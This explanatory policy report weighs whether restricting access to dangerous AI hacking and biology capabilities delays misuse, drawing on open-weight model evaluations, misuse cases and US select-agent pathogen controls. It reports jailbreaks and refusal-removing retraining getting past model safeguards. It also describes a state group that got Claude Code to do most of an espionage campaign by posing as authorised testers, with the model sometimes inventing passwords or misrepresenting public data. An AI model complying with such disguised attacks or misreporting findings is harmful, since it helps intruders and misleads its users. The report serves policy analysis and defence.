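The biggest problem with using these lags to judge restrictions, though, is that lags counted from public releases tend to be too short, because developers have the capability before they release it. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. None of these cyber figures applies to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

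### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

In June 2026, no open model was close to the strongest closed models at hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better that summer but still didn't catch up. Attacking one of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

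GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in one skill, writing exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives both models' scores. Given a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test of taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had managed none.

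Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of Z.ai's model, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model. In the security firm Irregular's tests of longer attacks, the model completed only three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best performance Irregular had recorded for an open model.

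Kimi K3.1 Pro then caught up on long attacks as well. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos Preview's successor on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest network.

An open model matched Mythos Preview on exploits less than five months after Anthropic announced it, and on long attacks after about seven months. That was faster than Anthropic expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In June, the company also forecast six to 12 months for its competitors, but GLM-5.3 arrived in less than three.

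Only a few dozen institutions could use Mythos Preview in its first months, so outsiders had little chance to distill it by copying its answers in bulk. Z.ai probably didn't need to distill Mythos Preview, though it may have learned from other American models.

### Two companies and the same kind of discovery

A restriction can also fail because someone else makes the same dangerous discovery. In December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The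 Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

Both companies made the discovery even though neither had released the model it was testing, so no outsider could have distilled either model or tricked it into revealing the result. If each of n other developers has a chance r of making a discovery in a given month, the chance that none of them has made it after t months is (1 − r)<sup>nt</sup>. If r is 5%, a discovery has a 54% chance of staying exclusive for six months with two other developers, and a 21% chance with five. Announcing that a weakness exists may raise r, because rivals then know that the search is worth the money.

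Two companies are a small sample, and these two are unusually alike, with comparable models and many of the same interests. Because neither has disclosed the details of the weaknesses it found, outsiders also can't tell whether they are identical. A developer six months behind might take six months longer to find them, or might never look. Even so, a company that keeps such a finding to itself should assume that someone else will have it within months rather than decades.

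### Stop the spread or prepare for it?

The strongest case for trying to stop the spread comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. To keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists and rogue states, they want governments to track the chips and keep them from smugglers, and developers to guard their models' weights and build in safeguards. They expect rival powers to share that interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. They also doubt that defenders can always keep up, since software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years.

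Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against that approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a capability may need an enormous amount of computing power, but the amount needed to match it keeps falling. To keep the capability restricted, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, eventually including machines that ordinary companies and people own. Toner considers this both unrealistic and authoritarian. She still sees the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as useful, and calls it an "adaptation buffer" in which to strengthen defences, for example by fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

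The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nonproliferation would need worldwide enforcement against a growing number of developers, because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and costs are falling. They also consider it brittle, since a single leak or defector can defeat it and leave a society that relied on it exposed. They would rather build resilience at the targets of attacks. A mail filter, for instance, stops a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

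Experience in 2026 supports Toner on the length of the delay. American export controls on chips were in force throughout, and Chinese open models still reached Mythos Preview's level within months. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, and stricter ones might lengthen it, but nothing so far suggests it could last for decades, as some nuclear secrets have. By June, Tom Uren had concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the debate about restricting Mythos was over. That goes too far, since a delay of a few months can be worth having.

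Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take years to change how they work. If they are right, hospitals and power companies will also be slow to adopt AI-assisted defences, while a criminal can download a new model in an afternoon. A head start matters more to defenders the longer they take to adopt these defences.

### What a six-month delay is worth

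Suppose defenders start work on the day a model first shows a dangerous ability, and need D months to deploy their defences. Without restriction, attackers have the ability from the same day, and the world is exposed for D months. If restriction delays attackers by L months, exposure falls to D − L months, or to zero if the defences are ready first. The table assumes a six-month delay and, purely for illustration, a 1% chance of catastrophe in each month of exposure.

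| | Defences take three months | Defences take two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure without restriction | 3 months | 24 months |
| Exposure with a six-month delay | none | 18 months |
| Exposure avoided | 3 months | 6 months |
| Chance of catastrophe without restriction | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the delay | 0% | 16.5% |

If defences arrive quickly, a six-month delay removes all of the exposure, and its last three months add nothing. If they arrive slowly, the delay removes only a quarter of the exposure but reduces risk by more, about five percentage points compared with three. If no defence is ever possible, the delay only postpones the danger.

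Organisations rarely all adopt defences at once. If they do so at a steady rate over two years and attackers catch up after six months, a quarter of them are protected by then. Total exposure, measured as the equivalent number of months with every organisation unprotected, falls from 12 to 6.75, a cut of 44%. Each extra month of delay reduces exposure by the share of organisations still unprotected at that point, so the early months reduce it most. For a catastrophe that needs only one unprotected target, such as a particular power grid, the less favourable figures in the table are a better guide.

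Delaying attackers' access has lasting value only if defenders use the time to prepare. If they don't start until attackers have the capability, a six-month delay only postpones the risk. The same is true if restricting access keeps some defenders from the tools they need and stretches a two-year job to two and a half years.

New capabilities also keep coming. If a new dangerous ability appeared every six months and each took two years to defend against, attackers would always have four that defenders had not fully dealt with. Delaying attackers' access to each one by six months would cut that to three for as long as the restrictions lasted, but defenders would never fully catch up.

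Some defences take only days or weeks, and even those can be too slow. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them, and an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build a working exploit this way, using only what was public when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. But preparing the experiments cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed.

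Firefox ships updates every week, which is fast for software. Even so, a fix published before the update ships can point attackers to a flaw in the version people are still using. Finding flaws early, as the members of Project Glasswing did, doesn't prevent this. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

Replacing cryptography is one of the slower fixes. After their December findings, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. A 2022 US presidential memorandum had set a target of 2035 for federal systems. Because such a migration can take years, six months of secrecy helps mainly if those with the most to lose switch first.

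It is still disputed whether delaying the spread of Mythos-level hacking prevented much harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, Lambert was nervous about that view but largely stood by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). However, by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's partners had been searching critical software for almost five months and had found thousands of flaws, so a quiet September is poor evidence that little would have happened in April without that work.

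## What has misuse of open and closed models shown?

Publishing a model's weights gives more kinds of people access to it than any other form of release, and nobody can reverse the decision. If risk grows with the number of actors, open-weight models should have caused more serious harm than closed ones. So far nobody has traced a catastrophe to either. One of the clearest cases of a state using AI to hack involved a closed model. The clearest harm from open models, fake sexual images of real people, is serious but far from catastrophic. This record is only slight evidence against restricting access, because open models were until recently too weak to help much with a catastrophe and their misuse is hard to detect.

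### What else changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can customise them more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't take them back or see what people do with them.

Only the first difference concerns the number of actors, and it doesn't always hold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which suggests about three trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A popular closed service may well have more users than a model that size. So if open models turned out to cause more harm, the reason could be the lack of monitoring rather than the number of people with access.

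Many people run open models through hosting companies, which know which models they serve and could watch for abuse. But an attacker can avoid hosts that do. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which tends to be weak in open models even before anyone tampers with it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten developers on biology questions they should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rates.

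Whether a model refuses also depends on how the user words the request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a published jailbreak, but never refused when they gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though CAISI measured how willing the model was to answer and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. AISI got past occasional refusals from another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again.

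Developers would prefer to remove the dangerous ability itself, so that an attacker who strips out a model's refusals gains little. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways to do this after training, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods both survived an attacker's retraining and left useful neighbouring skills intact. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot tried to act earlier by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, perhaps because much of hacking is ordinary programming and persistence.

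Open models may also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can study an open model to find flaws it shares with similar closed models, flaws that would be harder to find through a monitored service.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An open model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds almost no risk if Wikipedia has the same explanation. Assessing marginal risk is close to asking whether the model supplies the last thing an attacker lacks, which determines whether that attacker counts towards E in Sotos's survival model.

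Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

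Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had covered all of these steps. The other six weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't show on their own that open models had made the world more dangerous. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the paper did find a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, making the images took little skill, and some models ran on a phone.

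For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Much of that analysis has since aged.

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues in February 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | Models also write working exploits and attack whole networks |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Still true, and closed models can help anyone who evades their safeguards |
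| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Project Glasswing has added more than 100,000 discovered flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | In tests, GLM-5.3 built full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine and for Firefox |
| Ease of new defence | AI helps defenders more, because they have better access to their own systems | Public fixes can show attackers where the flaws are |
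| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | True for selected organisations, by a margin of months |

The fourth row has changed most, but it has gone only from having no evidence to having evidence from tests. A model that can write an exploit in a laboratory adds to the risk only if attackers use it and couldn't have got the exploit elsewhere.

The paper presenting the framework acknowledges that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. How much risk an open model adds also depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with web search but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards fail easily.

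The US government took a similar approach. The 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration for a report on open weights. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor open models for emerging risks and keep the capacity to respond quickly, but not to restrict the weights of the systems then available. It had also considered simply accepting or promoting openness. A year later, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, still thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but warned that this could change with the next generation.

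That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. The plan to respond quickly is the weak point, because a government that finds a dangerous ability in a published model is too late to stop its release. The leading open models also come from China, so a US agency can't order their developers to hold back the next one.

### How dangerous could an attacker make an open model?

Tests of an open model as released are a poor guide to what it can do after an attacker retrains it. So before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

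The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including questions about laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles like those used in competitions.

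In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It trailed human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing. In hacking, it never beat o3. Every model scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks unless it received hints, and the retrained model failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

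OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded gpt-oss stayed below this threshold even after the retraining. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Both findings supported the decision to publish gpt-oss.

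OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was much harsher than checking how often a model refuses. It was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models and so underestimated what those could do. But their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a well-funded attacker might have got further. As a precaution, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in training, but this appeared to achieve little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable closed model trained without that reduction.

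Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model scores 5% higher on some dangerous ability than the best one before it, each increase looks small, but ten releases raise the score by 63%. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk too. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold.

### Can a novice do the laboratory work?

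Biology benchmarks mostly test what a model knows, but making a biological weapon also requires practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

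Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and let them try as often as they liked. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

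Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

The study's designers had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to finish. So few people succeeded that a study of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The designers therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the step.

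In the transcripts, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and novices couldn't always tell that the sequences were wrong. This may explain why the models didn't help more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

All the models were closed, but the trial used versions without safety classifiers, so novices had something close to what an open-weight release would give them. An increase of 1.4 times would matter if many people were trying, but it falls far short of enabling every undergraduate to make a weapon. The results are less informative about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong sequence and may need help with only one step, and they don't cover models released since August 2025. The trial also did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one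 project.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is more worrying. It reports that three models from 2024, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and two closed ones, gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concludes that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But the later trial showed that accurate guidance doesn't make a novice able to follow it. Since the closed models gave comparable help, keeping Llama's weights private would have achieved little without better safeguards on the other two.

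### What the newer open models can do

Hacking needs no laboratory, so test results are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve. In August 2025, gpt-oss made no progress on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. However, the network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

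Kimi K3 was much weaker than the strongest models at the most dangerous kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. It produced none in 41 tasks, while they averaged 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it far more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, but it solved none of the company's harder set of problems. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since closed much of the gap with the strongest models.

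The lower prices of open models also add to marginal risk, because an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts needs only one to work. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model made less progress.

### Misuse on record

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm with authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per target. The attackers got into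 a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

This campaign is evidence against a simple contrast between safe closed models and dangerous open ones, because an ordinary commercial service with safeguards was enough for the attackers. But it also supports vetting customers. The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm, and Anthropic now asks customers who want relaxed safeguards to prove that they do. A state could set up a front company with real documents, but that takes longer than lying in a prompt.

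In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. In both campaigns, much of the effect came from older methods, such as front organisations and false identities, which operators can still use after a ban from ChatGPT.

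State-linked hackers have used open models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. The malware used an open-weight Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting files from the infected computer. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little.

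None of these cases came close to causing mass death or the lasting failure of a vital system. But they show that capable states will use whatever model is convenient, and in 2025 the best available model was often a closed one.

### What did detection and bans achieve?

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into some of their targets. Closing the accounts cut off their use of Claude, and the warnings gave victims a chance to limit the damage. If the same group had run an open model on its own hardware, no developer could have noticed the high volume of requests, and the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

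A ban hinders an attacker more if the next-best model is much worse. At the time, open models were further behind at hacking than they are now, so losing Claude probably set the group back. Today the same group could switch to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban hinders the influence campaigns even less, because many open models can write a convincing article. OpenAI's announcement may have hindered them more than the ban did, because it exposed the fake journalists and the front organisation, which take time to replace.

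Monitoring is most useful against long projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a 10% chance of detecting a user's plot in any week. A two-week project would then escape detection 81% of the time, an eight-week project like the laboratory trial 43% of the time, and a six-month project only 6% of the time. A careful attacker would lower the provider's chance by spreading the work over several accounts or asking only questions that look harmless. The developer of an open model has no chance of detecting a plot that uses a private copy.

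Misuse is also harder to detect in hacking than these cases suggest. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that searching for software flaws is not itself misuse, so a provider has to tell attackers from defenders who make almost identical requests. In biology, a single answer might be all an attacker needs, in which case banning the user afterward is too late. Closed access therefore limits catastrophic misuse mainly if the provider prevents the dangerous answer or detects a long project before it is finished.

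### Why a quiet record proves little

Catastrophes are so rare that a few years without one are consistent with almost any estimate of the risk. If open models had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing none in three years. At 1% a year, the chance would be 97%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower estimate only slightly. They do count against extremely high estimates, because at 50% a year the chance of seeing none would be only 13%.

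Published cases also give a distorted count of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can report misuse of Claude and ChatGPT because the requests pass through their systems, but nobody has a comparable view of how open models are used. Investigators could identify the model behind LameHug because the malware had to contact a hosting service. An exploit that an attacker prepared with an open model on private hardware may look just like one a person wrote. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, finding few known cases would be weak evidence of safety. Misuse of closed models may go unreported too, since their developers find only some of it and choose what to publish.

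The longest part of the record also covers older, less capable models. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attack that used an open model to find software flaws, but the open models of early 2024 were poor at finding them. The novices in the trial used models now well over a year old. By December 2026, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about three months and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro for one. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and investigators need more time to recognise its use, so the first open models capable enough to test the claim in hacking have barely been out long enough to produce a documented case.

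## What did restricting access to dangerous pathogens achieve?

Capable open-weight models are too new to have much of a record, but the United States has restricted access to dangerous pathogens for almost 30 years. Only registered institutions and approved people may possess the pathogens and toxins known as select agents. No known deadly attack has used a select agent from a US laboratory since the current system began in 2003. However, the attack that prompted this system probably came from a scientist with authorised access, and the number of laboratories working with such pathogens rose sharply afterwards.

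### From controlling shipments to checking people

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Concern about how easily people could get such organisms led Congress to act in 1996, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. The new law required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Institutions had to register only if they shipped or received a listed agent, so one that already had anthrax in a freezer and never sent any out did not have to report it.

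Congress closed that gap after somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the USA PATRIOT Act of that year was the first law to address possession of select agents. It barred "restricted persons" from possessing them, including people with criminal records and visitors from certain countries. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 then required anyone who wanted to possess, use or transfer a select agent to register, and required the government to check individuals.

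To register, an institution lists the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally disqualifies a person from having access, such as a serious conviction, and repeats the check every three years.

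Rules issued in 2012 added a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass killing or economic devastation, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. Institutions must assess each person's suitability before granting access to a Tier 1 agent, keep monitoring them afterwards, and give staff a way to report concerns about colleagues.

| Rules | What they control | Who can still get through |
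|---|---|---|
| 1996 law | Transfers between institutions | Anyone who already has the pathogen |
| 2001 and 2002 laws | Possession and use, with FBI record checks | Anyone with a clean record |
| 2012 Tier 1 rules | Suitability for the most dangerous agents | Anyone whose problems nobody notices or reports |

### The programme in 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, according to its latest annual report. Just over half the institutions (119) could work with Tier 1 agents. Universities made up the largest group, followed by state and local government laboratories.

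During the year, the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people as restricted. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying court finding about their mental health. Four people appealed unsuccessfully. People who know they are ineligible may never apply, so the checks may keep out more people than these figures show. But the grounds for refusal are poor indicators of whether someone wants to start an epidemic, and a careful attacker with a clean record would pass.

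In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. A release includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick or an animal bite, and none made anyone ill. One of the nine lost items was later found. The other eight losses were record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

The absence of reported thefts doesn't show that none occurred, because someone with access could take a trace of a bacterial culture, grow more elsewhere and leave a vial that looked untouched. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that inventories of biological agents were hard to control with existing technology. Counts of reported thefts therefore mostly include thefts by outsiders and careless insiders.

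The programme also points out that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and no member of the public is known to have fallen ill. This record depends partly on which strains the rules cover. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died after catching plague from a weakened laboratory strain, which the rules exempted because it was not considered dangerous.

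### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody in New Jersey posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least 22 people became ill and five died. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Spores had leaked from the letters in the sorting machines and reached people with no connection to the targets.

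The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which only about 20 laboratories were known to hold. For years public suspicion fell on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Hatfill had nothing to do with the attacks, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

Meanwhile, scientists working with the FBI noticed that a few of the colonies grown from the anthrax in the letters looked unusual. They traced the differences to genetic mutations, developed tests for four of them and used the tests on more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain collected from laboratories. Eight samples contained all four mutations. Records linked all eight to a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines there, had prepared the flask and looked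 after it. He had also helped the FBI to analyse the letters.

More than 100 people had potential access to the flask or to material from it, so investigators could not single out Ivins from the genetics and relied on other evidence. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before both sets of letters went out, and could not give a convincing reason. The FBI believed he had submitted a misleading sample in 2002 to hide the link to his flask. He also had a possible motive, because the vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was in trouble before the attacks and received new support after them. He had described paranoid and violent thoughts to colleagues and therapists.

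Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010. Some of his former colleagues doubted that he could have produced so much powder without anyone noticing.

At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the science and published its findings in 2011. It found the genetic results consistent with the flask being the source, but thought the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not explored thoroughly. Making the powder could have taken from a few days to several months, depending on the method. The committee did not consider the rest of the evidence or judge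 whether Ivins was guilty.

Whether the culprit was Ivins matters less here than whether the culprit had authorised access to a laboratory. The broader conclusion that it was an insider is more secure, because if the FBI picked the wrong person, the next most likely suspects are other people who worked with the Ames strain. An outsider could have stolen the spores, but nobody has found evidence of a break-in. The 1996 rules did nothing to stop an insider, since they regulated shipments and the flask never had to leave the building.

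An earlier attack shows how a lack of access can hinder attackers. In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. *Pathogen Security* describes the attack as unsuccessful and lists it among the events that later shaped pathogen controls. Genetic tests years later found that the cult had used a strain common in animal vaccines, which is nearly harmless to people. The spraying equipment also worked badly, so the attack might have failed even with a deadlier strain. Still, Aum failed despite having plenty of money and some trained scientists, whereas someone who probably had laboratory access killed five people by sending a small amount of anthrax by post.

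### Would better screening have caught him?

Ivins had no criminal record, and he kept his access when the FBI checks began in 2003. A more thorough check might have stopped him. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who studied his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have learned of it if it had looked.

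Such signs are easier to see afterwards. After the accusation against Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a national personnel reliability programme, like those for people who handle nuclear weapons. In 2009 the board advised against it. It found little evidence that such programmes could identify the rare person who would misuse a pathogen, and feared they would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage researchers to speak up about worrying behaviour.

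Consistent with this, GAO found in the same year that some institutions had set up personnel reliability programs since 2001 to deal with insider threats, but that nobody had evaluated what the programs cost or whether they worked.

Screening is difficult largely because attackers are rare. Suppose one of the 8,902 people approved in 2024 was dangerous, and a psychological screen could catch 95% of dangerous people while wrongly flagging only 2% of the others. No existing test is known to be that accurate, but even this one would flag about 178 harmless people while probably catching the dangerous one. Institutions would then have to suspend everyone flagged or find another way to tell them apart.

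The Tier 1 rules were a compromise that required suitability assessments but left them to each institution. This relies on employers to look for problems in people they have already chosen to hire and may find hard to replace. Anthropic similarly lets companies in its Red Team tier attest to their own background checks.

### More laboratories after the attack

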